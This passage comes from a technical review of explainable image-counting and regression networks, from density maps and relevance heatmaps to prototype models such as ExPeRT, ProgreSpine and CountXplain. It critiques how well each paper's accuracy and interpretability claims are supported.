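| CSRNet | 2.2 | 13.5 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Best of the nine earlier methods | 2.2 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Separate counter, no message passing | 1.2 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Separate counter with message passing | 0.8 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

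The full method has the lowest error on every dataset, by 64% on DCC, 36% on MBM, 16% on the VGG cells and 5% on ADI. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to separating counting from localization, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. It doesn't test the same VGG-19 network learning both tasks together, and the nine competitors differ in many other ways. The best evidence for the separation is that, without message passing, the separate counter still has lower error than the best earlier method on DCC and MBM, though it is no better on ADI and the VGG cells.

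Li, Ach and Gerig simply summed the density map. Their MAE on the VGG cells was 2.05, half that of the separate counter, but their errors on the other three datasets were much higher. The two groups split and prepared the images differently, so neither set of results shows which design is better.

A reviewer of the 2024 version of *Rethinking Cell Counting Methods* raised a concern in the reviews published by MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. A pathologist who doubts a count might check it against the map of cells, but here "the count is disjoint to the cell centroid map". Zheng and colleagues replied that the two are not disjoint, because the localizer receives features that the counter has learned.

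This reply shows that the outputs are related, but they can still disagree. The design doesn't force the detailed map to add up to the reported count. The counter could return 102 cells while the map adds up to 97, and a pathologist couldn't tell which was right. The coarse grid does add up to the count, but training constrains only its total. One region's sum can be too high as long as another's is too low, so comparing regional sums with a hand count proves little.

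The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had tested whether the map shows the cells in the right places. Zheng and colleagues answered that matching predicted cells to real ones is difficult and that the field lacks effective measures. Yet Morelli and colleagues and Li, Ach and Gerig had already reported precision and recall for cell positions. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a set distance of a labelled cell. The reviewer accepted the replies and recommended publication.

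Another reviewer asked how the method compares with counting the objects that a segmentation network finds. Zheng and colleagues considered that comparison unfair because segmentation networks need object outlines for training and their method doesn't. The comparison would now be reasonable because pretrained tools such as CellPoseSAM are available. It would show how much accuracy, if any, users gain by giving up a count based on cells they can see.

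### Correcting the total inside the map

*Self-normalized density map (SNDM) for counting microbiological objects* (Graczyk, Pawłowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem and a different solution. The researchers trained a density map network on 5,656 photographs of Petri dishes with up to 100 bacterial colonies each. It counted well up to about 60 colonies but undercounted above that. On a dish with 72 colonies it predicted 63, even though the map had spots in the right places. To find the cause, they ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and also trained 20 copies on different samples of the data. The predictions varied most at the spots, so they concluded that the network could locate colonies but gave them the wrong total weight.

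Their solution is to have the network also calculate a factor *β* from the image. The network's last step turns each raw map value *S* into a density with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. The corrected network applies the sigmoid to *βS* instead. Training adds a penalty of ½(1 − *β*)², which keeps *β* close to 1, and on the test images it stayed between 0.96 and 1.06. Even changes this small can matter, since raising *β* from 1 to 1.06 lowers the density for a raw value of −5 from 0.0067 to 0.0050, about a quarter less.

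The correction reduced the MAE from 5.74 to 3.65 colonies, and the count for the dish with 72 colonies became 71. Two detectors that draw a box around each colony had errors of 4.75 and 4.31. These checkable detectors were more accurate than the plain density map and worse than the corrected one by about a colony or less, but their training images must be labeled with boxes instead of dots.

Unlike the separate counter, this design keeps the count equal to the sum of the displayed map, so a user can still compare any region with a hand count. But *β* depends on the whole dish, so colonies on one side can alter the density on the other. The method also fails badly on some dishes. On one with 19 large colonies of one species and 58 small ones of another, the network counted 29 colonies instead of 77. Graczyk and colleagues attribute the error to the mixture of sizes, because the right value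 of *β* depends on colony size and a single value applies to the whole dish. A microbiologist who compares the map with the photograph has a good chance of noticing that most of the small colonies are missing.

### Heatmaps for a single number

If a network returns only a number, a post-hoc heatmap is one way to locate the objects it counted. Dobrescu, Giuffrida and Tsaftaris (2019) tried this in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks For Regression In Leaf Counting*, with a VGG-16 network that counts the leaves of young Arabidopsis and tobacco plants. The network's count was off by 0.74 leaves on average and exactly right on 41% of the images.

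Dobrescu and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the predicted count backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the shares reach the pixels. The total stays the same at every step. The team used a weight of 2 for positive contributions and 1 for negative ones, a setting that had worked well in earlier experiments.

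Suppose a neuron has a share of 9 to pass back, and its three inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2. With weights of 2 and 1, the positive inputs split 2 × 9 = 18 in the ratio 3 to 1, so they receive 13.5 and 4.5. The negative input receives −9, so the total is still 9. With weights of 1 and 0, which the method also allows, the inputs would receive 6.75, 2.25 and 0. The network and its count are the same in both cases, but the third input looks strongly negative with the first weights and irrelevant with the second.

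The heatmaps were brightest along the edges of the leaf blades and mostly dark on the soil. Dobrescu and colleagues then edited a photograph of a plant with nine leaves. The network still counted nine when they replaced the centres of several leaves with soil, and when they removed several leaf stalks. When they pasted in an extra, detached leaf, it counted ten. In another image, a black box over one leaf lowered the count from 13 to 12, while a box over the background left it at 13.

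These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show how changing the image affects the count. They support the claim that the network can count leaves without their centres and stalks, at least in the edited photograph. Dobrescu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the edges are the most important part of the plant for the count, but they don't report the obvious test of removing the edges and keeping the centres.

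One of the researchers' own checks shows why a heatmap isn't enough to explain the count. In the network's last convolutional layer, every image's heatmap also had a bright strip along the top, far from the plant. When the researchers set that strip to zero, the average error stayed at 0.74 leaves. When they kept only the strip, the error rose to 9.71 and the network never got the count right. Only this intervention revealed that the count didn't depend on the highlighted strip.

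This kind of heatmap also can't be used to check the count leaf by leaf. Its values add up to the predicted count, but nothing pushes the values on each leaf to add up to 1, as training does for a density map. If the network counts nine leaves on a plant with ten, the heatmap may highlight the edges of all ten, so the user won't know which leaf the network missed.

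## Can a model that outputs one number explain it without losing accuracy?

The leaf-counting network returned one number, and its heatmap came from a separate procedure. A self-explaining network can instead calculate the number from examples called prototypes, each with a numeric prototype label such as an age or a disease grade. It predicts a weighted average of these labels, giving the most weight to the prototypes that most resemble the image. A doctor can then see a predicted age of 65 beside the scans used to calculate it and those patients' ages. Such networks have often matched black boxes at predicting grades and ages, but they have done much worse at counting cells, partly because they average the labels.

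### Averaging prototype labels

Hesse and Namburete (2022), in *INSightR-Net*, adapted ProtoPNet's prototype layer to grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Grades run from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most severe). A ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, turns a photograph of the retina into a grid of 9 by 9 feature vectors. For each of 50 prototypes, the network finds the closest of these 81 vectors and converts its squared distance *d* into a similarity,

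*s* = 1 / (*d*/*d*max + *ε*),

where *d*max is the largest distance possible and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The predicted grade is

*ŷ* = Σ *w*ⱼ*l*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, with *w*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ*r*ⱼ,

where *l*ⱼ is the label of prototype *j* and *r*ⱼ is a positive importance that the network learns for it.

Suppose three prototypes with labels 3, 2 and 1 lie at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 and have equal importance. If we ignore *ε*, similarity is inversely proportional to distance, so the weights are in the ratio 10 to 5 to 1. The prediction is (10 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 16 = 2.56, and the closest prototype has 63% of the weight. ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity would give that prototype only 42% and the farthest one 22%, for a prediction of 2.20. Hesse and Namburete changed the formula so that fewer prototypes would dominate each prediction.

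The prototypes have fixed labels, set before training in equal steps from −0.9 to 4.9. This range is wider than the range of grades because an average with positive weights on every label can't reach the highest or lowest one, so some prototypes have labels that no retina could have. Projection moves each prototype to the closest patch in the training set without changing the prototype's label. During training, a penalty pulls patches towards prototypes whose labels are within half a grade of the image's grade, which makes it likely, but not certain, that a prototype's patch suits its label.

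Hesse and Namburete trained the network five times on different parts of the training data and tested each version on the same 6,030 photographs, 1,206 of each grade. They did the same with an ordinary ResNet-18 that started from the same pretrained backbone.

| Network | MAE (grades) | Prototypes needed for 80% of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.59 | – |
| INSightR-Net | 0.59 | 14.6 |
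| INSightR-Net with ProtoPNet's similarity | 0.61 | 19.2 |
| INSightR-Net with a penalty on only the nearest prototype | 0.60 | 9.9 |

Always answering grade 2 would give an MAE of 1.2 on these images, and both networks roughly halve that error. Their errors varied by only about 0.004 between training runs, so even a loss of 0.02 grades would have been visible. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because INSightR-Net had an extra convolutional block and trained for up to 60 passes through the data instead of 30. Still, it is good evidence that averaging labels didn't reduce accuracy on this task.

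The explanation is long, though. On average, a doctor would have to look at 14.6 of the 50 prototypes to account for 80% of a prediction. In the example that Hesse and Namburete show, the top three prototypes supply 33% of the weight, yet they argue that people fully understand an explanation only if it involves a few concepts. The version in the last row of the table has a shorter explanation but is 0.01 grades less accurate. Its penalty pulls each image towards its nearest prototype instead of its nearest three, and many prototypes end up almost unused.

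### Matching whole images

Hesse, Dinsdale and Namburete (2023), in *Prototype Learning for Explainable Brain Age Prediction*, introduced ExPeRT, a network that estimates age from a brain scan. A gap between estimated and true age may be a sign of disease in adults, and in a fetus it helps show how far the brain has developed. Ageing often changes brain structure gradually, which a single image patch captures poorly. Each ExPeRT prototype therefore represents a whole training image as a grid of 25 feature vectors for ultrasound or 30 for MRI.

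To compare an image with a prototype, ExPeRT has to decide which patches to compare. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two collections. The distance between the image and the prototype is

*d* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ,

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the distance between patch *i* of the image and patch *j* of the prototype, and *q*ᵢⱼ is how much of patch *i* the network matches to patch *j*. Every patch has the same total amount to match. Optimal transport looks for the values of *q* that make *d* smallest, and ExPeRT uses a slightly smoothed version that is faster to compute.

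Suppose the image and the prototype have two patches each. The first image patch is at a distance of 0.8 from the first prototype patch and 0.1 from the second, while the second image patch is 0.2 from the first and 0.9 from the second. Matching them in order gives an average distance of (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. Matching them crosswise gives (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15, so optimal transport chooses the crosswise match. Fetal ultrasound images require this kind of matching because the skull usually casts a shadow over one half of the brain. If the left half is visible in one image and the right half in the other, matching in order would compare brain with shadow. ExPeRT learned to match the visible halves only when Hesse and colleagues added a training penalty that compares each image with its mirror image.

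Another penalty makes distances correspond to differences in age. After multiplication by a learned scale, the distance *D* from a scan to a prototype should equal the gap between their ages. The prediction averages the labels of all prototypes within a radius *r*, with weights that follow a Gaussian,

*w* = exp(−*D*² / (2(*r*/3)²)).

The radius is 3 days for fetal scans and 3 years for adult ones. If no prototype lies within it, there are no labels to average, so Hesse and colleagues used the label of the closest prototype in their tests.

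They tested ExPeRT on 4,290 fetal ultrasound images and 561 adult MRI images by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. These are the MAEs:

| Network | Fetal ultrasound (days) | Adult MRI (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 (black box) | 4.10 | 5.89 |
| ExPeRT | 3.99 | 5.57 |
| ExPeRT with averaged features instead of patch matching | 4.08 | 5.80 |
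| ExPeRT without its two extra layers | 4.16 | 8.02 |
| INSightR-Net | 4.22 | 6.43 |

None of three other black-box baselines did better than ResNet-18. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the assumed trade-off between explainability and accuracy does not hold. ExPeRT's lead is small, however. On MRI, where errors on individual images have a standard deviation of about 4.5 years, the lead is 0.32 years, with a standard error of about 0.27 years if the two networks' errors are independent. On ultrasound, the lead is 0.11 days, with a standard error of 0.07 days under the same assumption. An image-by-image comparison would be more precise, but Hesse and colleagues don't report one. The figures make a large loss of accuracy unlikely but don't establish a gain.

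Some of ExPeRT's accuracy may also come from two extra convolutional layers rather than from its prototypes. These layers sit between its ResNet-18 backbone and the prototypes, and without them its error on MRI is 8.02 years, far worse than the black box's. The plain ResNet-18 doesn't have these layers and might have improved with them too.

Hesse and colleagues found that INSightR-Net, which had matched a ResNet-18 on retinal images, was less accurate than a ResNet-18 by 3% on ultrasound and 9% on MRI. They also found that its prototypes did not correspond to parts of the image that reveal age.

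### Several prototypes for one age

Two spines of the same age can look quite different; one may have worn discs in the neck and the other a curved lower back. ExPeRT's training penalty handles this poorly because it pushes prototypes with the same label, such as three labelled 63, toward the same distance from any given scan.

*ProgreSpine* (Bazargani, Basar and colleagues, 2025) changed this penalty and extended ExPeRT to three-dimensional MRI. Its network has 93 prototypes, three for every second year of age. For each age, the penalty applies to a weighted average of the distances to its three prototypes, where a distance *d* has weight *e*^(−*d*). With distances of 2, 5 and 9, this average is 2.15, so in practice only the closest prototype has to be at the right distance, and the other two can represent other kinds of wear.

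For one 65-year-old patient, the closest prototype is labelled 63 and lies at a distance of 1.78, and another with the same label lies at 3.51. With a radius of 5, the Gaussian gives them weights of 0.57 and 0.11. A prototype labelled 25 lies at 38.24 and gets no weight. The patient and the closest prototype both have a straightened, worn neck section and several bulging discs in the lower back. The network estimated the patient's age at 65.48. Bazargani and colleagues also use the validation data to correct a bias towards the mean age, so a doctor redoing the final calculation needs that correction as well as the labels and weights.

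They compared ProgreSpine with a simple fully convolutional network (SFCN), a black box with a similar feature extractor. They also built a three-dimensional version of ExPeRT with ProgreSpine's feature extractor. All the networks predicted the ages of 1,069 people.

| Network | MAE (years) |
| --- | --- |
| SFCN trained on squared error | 3.90 |
| SFCN trained on ordered age groups | 3.83 |
| 3D ExPeRT, one prototype per age | 4.44 |
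| 3D ExPeRT, repeated ages | 4.10 |
| ProgreSpine | 3.61 |
| ProgreSpine without repeated ages | 4.61 |
| ProgreSpine with averaged features instead of patch matching | 3.85 |

ProgreSpine was more accurate than the better black box by 0.22 years. Bazargani and colleagues don't report how much the error varies between training runs, but two versions in their table give some indication. Without repeated ages, the new penalty averages only one distance, so it is almost the same as ExPeRT's. Yet the errors of those two versions differ by 0.17 years. The number of prototypes may account for some of this difference, but if details like that can shift the error by 0.17 years, a lead of 0.22 years isn't reliable.

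The data are also private and come from one organisation, as a reviewer for the MICCAI conference pointed out. Bazargani and colleagues replied that the scans were made at ten clinics on scanners from two manufacturers, but agreed that the network still needs testing elsewhere.

ExPeRT was slightly more accurate than its black-box baselines on brain images but 0.61 years less accurate on spine images. INSightR-Net matched black-box accuracy on retinal images but fell short of it on brain images. Both designs did best in the papers that introduced them, where their designers had chosen the settings to suit the data. A tie or a win in a single paper is therefore weak evidence of how a design will perform on another dataset, even when the comparison is sound.

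### Position between two prototypes

Similarity to a prototype doesn't show whether a person is older or younger than the prototype, so a face that somewhat resembles a 30-year-old's could belong to someone of 25 or 35. *ProtoPairNet* (Gurung, Ragodos and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) addresses this by using prototypes in pairs. The network treats age as changing steadily along the straight line between the feature vectors of the two prototypes. It projects the image's feature vector onto this line and reads off the age at that point.

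The network scores every pair of prototypes for relevance and bases its prediction on the most relevant pair. A user therefore has two images to look at, compared with the 14.6 that account for most of an INSightR-Net prediction. In one example, the person is 26 and the pair has labels of 3 and 54. The image lies 1.29 from the younger prototype and 1.84 from the older one, so it is 1.29 / (1.29 + 1.84) = 41% of the way along. The predicted age is 3 plus 41% of 51, or about 24.

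Gurung and colleagues contrast this with averaging. The same face has similarities of 0.42 and 0.40 to the two prototypes, and they give the weighted mean as 22.86. But that is the sum 0.42 × 3 + 0.40 × 54, which they haven't divided by the total weight of 0.82. Dividing gives a weighted mean of 27.9. Both this and the pair's estimate of 24.08 are off by 1.9 years, so the example gives no reason to expect pairs to be more accurate than averaging.

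The abstract of *ProtoPairNet* claims performance on par with black-box networks, both on images and in control tasks where a program chooses continuous actions. It also reports that user studies favoured the design. It doesn't name the black-box networks or give any error figures, so its results can't be compared with INSightR-Net's error of 0.59 grades or ProgreSpine's error of 3.61 years.

### Why counts are harder to average

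An average with positive weights lies between the smallest and largest label. Suppose three prototypes have labels of 20, 60 and 100 cells, and a new image contains 180 cells. The prediction can't exceed 100, even if all the weight goes to the third prototype. Negative weights would remove the limit, since 3 × 100 − 2 × 60 = 180, but the explanation would include a negative resemblance, which has no obvious meaning. ProtoPairNet has the same limit as long as it places the image between the two prototypes of a pair.

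This limit rarely matters when a model predicts age, because human ages have a known range and a developer can collect scans that cover nearly all of it. ProgreSpine predicts ages that are too low for people over 80, but so did the black boxes in the same test, probably because only 25 of the 10,611 people in the dataset were that old. Counts, however, have no natural maximum, and the next culture plate may well hold twice as many cells as any in the training set. A developer can add a prototype with a label of 400, as Hesse and Namburete added labels below grade 0. But projection turns every prototype into a real training image, so if no training image holds 400 cells, the prototype's picture won't match its label.

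Gaps between prototype labels also cause errors. Suppose the labels are 50 cells apart and the network has learned distances perfectly, so that an image with 110 cells lies 10 from the prototype labelled 100 and 40 from the one labelled 150. With a radius of 45, ExPeRT's formula gives weights of 0.80 and 0.03 and predicts 102, an error of 8 cells caused by the averaging alone. With a radius of 5, the image has no prototype in range. ExPeRT's 100 prototypes for adult brains are only about 0.7 years apart, and the same formula is almost exact there.

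Another problem with INSightR-Net is that, like ProtoPNet, it keeps only the closest patch for each prototype, and that patch reveals little about how many cells the whole image contains.

Whole-image prototypes should do better than patches because optimal transport compares the entire contents of two images. For example, an image and a prototype might each be divided into 25 patches that hold at most one cell each. If the image has 12 cells and the prototype has 8, the optimal plan matches 8 cells with cells and 13 empty patches with empty patches, wherever they are. The image's other four cells have to be matched with empty patches, so the distance is proportional to the difference in counts. ExPeRT can therefore learn to count in principle. Crowded images are harder because each patch's feature vector would have to reflect how many cells the patch holds.

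### ExPeRT on cells

Mohammed and colleagues compared CountXplain with ExPeRT on two cell datasets. They argue that prototype labels are impractical for counting because images from a single experiment can contain from zero to thousands of cells. Over five trials, ExPeRT's MAE was 4.63 ± 2.19 cells on DCC (about 14% of the average count) and 37.24 ± 15.28 on the DAPI images from IDCIA (about 26%). CSRNet and CountXplain had errors of about 2.6 cells on DCC and 3.5 on IDCIA.

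The gap is larger on IDCIA, even though the procedure there favoured ExPeRT. Distances to the prototypes were so large that the radius of 5 used for DCC didn't work, so Mohammed and colleagues tried values from 5 to 200 and kept the lowest MAE in each trial. They don't say which images they used for this search. If they used the test images, ExPeRT's true error is probably higher than the reported 37.24.

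ExPeRT was at a disadvantage in the number of prototypes it had. Mohammed and colleagues gave it 6 on DCC and 8 on IDCIA, the numbers that worked best for CountXplain. Hesse and colleagues had used 100, and on fetal ultrasound they found that accuracy improved with more prototypes before levelling off. CountXplain needs only a handful because its prototypes represent what cells and background look like, while ExPeRT's have to cover the whole range of counts. If eight labels were spread evenly from 0 to 350, they would be 50 cells apart, as in the calculation above. It is unknown how much of the error 100 prototypes would remove, and with only 100 training images, almost every image would have to serve as a prototype.

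Mohammed and colleagues left INSightR-Net out of their comparison because they consider it suited to ordered grades and not to counts. But Hesse and colleagues had already used it to predict ages in days and years, so it could have been tested on cell counts too.

Mohammed and colleagues describe ExPeRT as trading accuracy for interpretability, but its lower accuracy in their experiment could also come from how it was trained. CSRNet and CountXplain learn from a dot on every cell, while ExPeRT learns only from the total for each image. With few training images, dots alone can make a counter much more accurate, as they did on Lempitsky and Zisserman's synthetic bacteria. Measuring how much accuracy ExPeRT loses on cells by explaining its counts would require training an ordinary ResNet-18 on the same totals, as Hesse and colleagues did for age prediction.

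## Can prototypes be built into a density map network at no cost?

CountXplain puts its prototypes inside a density map network, which avoids ExPeRT's problem of averaging whole-image totals. On two sets of cell images, its average error was within a tenth of a cell of CSRNet's. Mohammed and colleagues conclude that it is interpretable "without compromising counting effectiveness". But CountXplain starts from a CSRNet already trained to count, so a large loss of accuracy would have been surprising. Some prototypes can also add to the count while others subtract from it, a weakness in the explanations that can't be seen in the error figures.

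### The layers of CountXplain

Mohammed and colleagues first train an ordinary CSRNet on the cell images. They then keep everything up to its 64 features per location, freeze those layers so that their weights no longer change, and train new layers on top. They resize every image to 256 by 256 pixels, which gives a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024, locations. At each location, the new layers perform four steps:

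1. A 1 × 1 convolution replaces the 64 features with 64 weighted sums of them, using the same weights everywhere in the image.
2. A sigmoid squeezes each sum to between 0 and 1.
3. The prototype layer compares the resulting vector with each prototype, using ProtoPNet's similarity formula.
4. The readout adds up the similarities *S*, each multiplied by a learned weight *θ*, so the density is Σ *θ*ᵢ*S*ᵢ.

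The version for DCC has three cell and three background prototypes, and the version for IDCIA has four of each. The background prototypes let biologists see what kinds of debris and empty space the network has learned to recognise.

Here is the calculation for one location on a cell, with four prototypes and two features instead of 64. The backbone outputs (3, 1). The convolution computes 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.4 and −0.5 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = −0.8, and the sigmoid turns these into 0.80 and 0.31.

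| Prototype | Vector | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell A | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.010 | 4.60 | 0.060 | 0.276 |
| Cell B | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.094 | 2.45 | 0.050 | 0.123 |
| Background C | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.368 | 1.31 | −0.020 | −0.026 |
| Background D | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.838 | 0.79 | −0.025 | −0.020 |

The contributions add up to a density of 0.35, most of which comes from the resemblance to cell A.

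### Three training losses

A network trained only to predict density could put its prototypes anywhere that happened to help. CountXplain therefore minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*density + *L*proto-feature + 100 × *L*diversity.

The density loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and target maps, much as in CSRNet.

The prototype-to-feature loss pulls the cell prototypes towards cells and the background prototypes towards background. In each training image, it uses the location where the target density is highest and the location where it is lowest:

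*L*proto-feature = (average squared distance from the cell prototypes to the features at the densest location) + (average squared distance from the background prototypes to the features at the emptiest location).

This loss draws all the cell prototypes to the single densest location in an image, which tends to be where cells crowd together. It doesn't draw any prototype towards an isolated or faint cell. Some DCC images contain no cells, so every location has a target density of zero and the choice of "densest" location is arbitrary. Unless the program skips these images, they pull the cell prototypes towards background.

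Left alone, this loss could make all the prototypes in a group the same. The diversity loss counteracts that by penalising pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold *τ* of 0.8. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way.) For each group *g* with *K* prototypes, the penalty is

*L*g = 1 / (*K*(*K* − 1)) × Σ max(0, cos(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) − *τ*),

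where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prototypes. The diversity loss is half the sum of the penalties for the two groups. Suppose the three pairs of cell prototypes have cosines of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. They exceed the threshold by 0.15, 0.05 and 0. Each pair appears twice in the sum, so the penalty is 0.40 / 6 = 0.067, which adds about 3.3 to the total loss after halving and multiplying by 100.

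When the threshold *τ* was 0, one of the cell prototypes for DCC responded to background instead of cells. Mohammed and colleagues explain that a threshold of 0 does not allow for subtle variations between cells. The sigmoid probably makes this worse because it turns every feature into a positive number. Two vectors of positive numbers always have a cosine above 0, so the penalty would keep pushing prototypes apart however different they already were. Even two vectors of 64 random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, just under the threshold that CountXplain uses.

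Training lasts up to 500 passes through the data, with a projection step every 100. Anyone repeating the experiment should use the paper's settings, because the example commands that Mohammed and colleagues published with their code use 20 prototypes and give all three losses a weight of 1, which makes the diversity loss a hundred times weaker relative to the other two than it is in the paper.

### The accuracy results

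Mohammed and colleagues ran five trials on each dataset. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the MAE, in cells. They took the figure for SAU-Net, another density map network, from its original paper.

| Network | DCC | IDCIA (DAPI part) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CountXplain | 2.59 ± 0.23 | 3.42 ± 0.40 |
| CSRNet | 2.61 ± 0.27 | 3.49 ± 0.68 |
| SAU-Net | 3.0 ± 0.3 | – |

CountXplain's mean error is lower by 0.02 cells per image on DCC and 0.07 on IDCIA, far less than the variation between trials. Over the full test sets, these differences total about 1.5 cells across DCC's 76 images and 1.3 cells across IDCIA's 19. These results are no evidence that the prototypes made the count better or worse.

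Mohammed and colleagues also say that CountXplain matches the state of the art, but the evidence for this is weaker. Although CountXplain matched the network it was built on, more accurate counters were already available. Zheng and colleagues' separate counter had an error of only 0.8 cells on DCC in their own tests. CSRNet's error in those tests was 2.2, close to its error in the CountXplain tests, so the different data splits probably don't explain the whole gap between the two counters. Mohammed and colleagues cite an earlier version of Zheng and colleagues' work but leave it out of their comparison.

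Mohammed and colleagues chose these datasets partly because their images are large, which they say makes it harder for a self-explaining network to stay accurate. They point out that ProtoVAE, a self-explaining classifier, had been shown to keep its accuracy only on images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. But CountXplain works on images resized to 256 by 256 pixels, and one location in its density map covers about 25 by 19 pixels of an original 800 by 600 image. The results therefore don't show what would happen at full resolution.

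It isn't clear whether both networks received images of the same size. Mohammed and colleagues report resizing the images in both datasets, but also say they trained CSRNet on one image at a time to allow for varying sizes. If CSRNet received the original images, the two networks tied while working at different resolutions.

### Why a tie was likely

In the design by Li and colleagues, CSRNet's readout is a weighted sum of these 64 features, and training shaped the features to make that sum accurate. CountXplain's new layers start from the same trained features, so they only have to recover a sum that is already known to work.

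In principle, two prototypes are enough. Let the new convolution calculate CSRNet's weighted sum *z* as one of its outputs and hold the other 63 constant. The sigmoid turns *z* into a number *u* between 0 and 1. Put a cell prototype at *u* = 1 and a background prototype at *u* = 0, so that the squared distances are (1 − *u*)² and *u*². If we ignore the small constant in the similarity formula, the difference between the two similarities is

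*S*cell − *S*background = 2 log(*u* / (1 − *u*)) + log((1 + (1 − *u*)²) / (1 + *u*²)).

For a sigmoid, log(*u* / (1 − *u*)) equals *z*, so the first term is 2*z*. The second term is a correction that always lies between −0.69 and 0.69. The difference is 0.40, 0.81 and 1.64 when *z* is 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so it is almost proportional to *z*. The prototype layer can therefore nearly reproduce CSRNet's readout with one positive and one negative weight of the same size. Scaling *z* down, and the weights up to compensate, makes the match arbitrarily close.

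The trained network has less freedom than this, because projection requires every prototype to come from a real patch and two of the losses move the prototypes for reasons unrelated to the count. These restrictions may explain why Mohammed and colleagues found a higher error with only one prototype of each kind than with the six or eight they settled on. Their own explanation is that two prototypes can't capture the variety of cells. Accuracy isn't guaranteed under either explanation, but six or eight prototypes were enough to restore it.

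The new convolution, prototypes and readout are also small, with about 4,600 trainable parameters in total, compared with roughly 16 million in CSRNet. All the layers that interpret the image are the same in both networks. ProtoPNet's training put accuracy at greater risk because Chen and colleagues trained the backbone together with the prototypes, and most versions lost some accuracy.

So the experiment suggests that a developer who already has a good density map network can replace its last step with a prototype layer and keep its accuracy. The second stage of training needs no new labels, which may appeal to labs with working counters. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a counter that learns its features and prototypes together from the start. Joint training could produce features that suit the prototypes better, or it could reduce accuracy. Testing this would require training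 the same architecture with the backbone unfrozen, from the same initial weights as CSRNet.

Freezing the backbone also limits the explanation. CSRNet learned its features to predict density, which doesn't require separating patterns that a biologist would distinguish. If two types of cell add the same amount to the count, the backbone may give them nearly the same feature vector, so no prototype could distinguish them.

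### The same accuracy with a worse explanation

When Mohammed and colleagues removed the prototype-to-feature loss, the MAE on DCC was 2.60 cells, practically the same as the full version's 2.59. But several background prototypes now looked like cells, so a biologist checking what the network treats as background would have seen pictures of the objects it was supposed to count.

The count stays accurate because the readout can adjust to almost any set of prototypes. If a "background" prototype resembles a cell, the readout can give it a positive weight, or give it a negative weight and compensate with a larger positive weight elsewhere. The developer labels half of the prototypes "background", and only the prototype-to-feature loss connects that label with what they look like.

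Many different prototype layers on the same backbone count about equally well, so a developer can pick one with sensible prototypes with almost no loss of accuracy. Semenova and colleagues made a similar argument about large Rashomon sets in general. But for the same reason, a low MAE is no evidence that the prototypes make sense, and a team that checked only MAE would have had no reason to prefer the version with sensible prototypes.

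Removing the diversity loss did a different kind of damage. The table gives the distances between prototypes of the same group.

| Training | Cell, smallest | Cell, average | Background, smallest | Background, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without diversity loss | 0.69 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With diversity loss | 1.66 | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Without the diversity loss, the background prototypes were almost identical. The cell prototypes differed more, but the patches closest to different prototypes often overlapped, so a user would have seen much the same part of the image several times. Mohammed and colleagues say that the loss maintains counting performance, but they don't report an MAE for the version without it.

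Duplicate prototypes also make the weights meaningless. Suppose three background prototypes are identical and each has a similarity of 2 at some location. Weights of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 add −0.6 to the density in total, and so do weights of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.4. But with the second set, the user would read that resemblance to the first background prototype added a whole cell.

### The expert survey

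Mohammed and colleagues surveyed three experts to find out whether the prototypes look like what they should represent. Each expert had more than two years' experience counting cells in microscope images. They saw 24 images with boxes around the regions most similar to a prototype. A program drew the boxes around connected areas in the top 1% of each similarity map. For each image, the experts said whether the boxes marked cells or non-cell artefacts and rated how easy it was to tell, from 1 (hard) to 3 (easy).

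Mean agreement was 97.25% for both the cell and the background prototypes. This is consistent with three experts judging 12 images of each kind, with one dissenting answer out of 36 in each group. The mean ease rating was 2.69 for cell prototypes and 3.00 for background prototypes, so all three experts rated every background image as easy, including the one on which they disagreed.

The survey tests something that the MAE doesn't measure. If the experts had seen the version without the prototype-to-feature loss, they would probably have labeled many of its background boxes as cells. Mohammed and colleagues didn't run that comparison, which would have shown how sensitive the survey is.

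But the experts answered an easy question. It had only two options, so guessing would be right about half the time. A box around the brightest part of CSRNet's own density map would also usually contain cells, so a black-box network without prototypes might have passed the cell half of the survey. The experts also didn't have to say how the cell prototypes differed from one another, although the diversity loss is meant to make them differ.

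The boxes also left out most of each map. In a grid of 1,024 locations, the top 1% is about ten. The count is a sum over all 1,024 locations, but the experts' answers don't cover how a prototype behaves at the other thousand or so.

### When one prototype subtracts from another

A prototype contributes to the density even where it matches poorly. ProtoPNet computes the similarity *S* as the logarithm of (*d* + 1) / (*d* + *e*), where *d* is the squared distance and *e* is a constant less than 1. The numerator is always larger than the denominator, so *S* is positive at every distance. A patch of empty background therefore has some similarity to every cell prototype, and if all the weights were positive, its density would always be positive.

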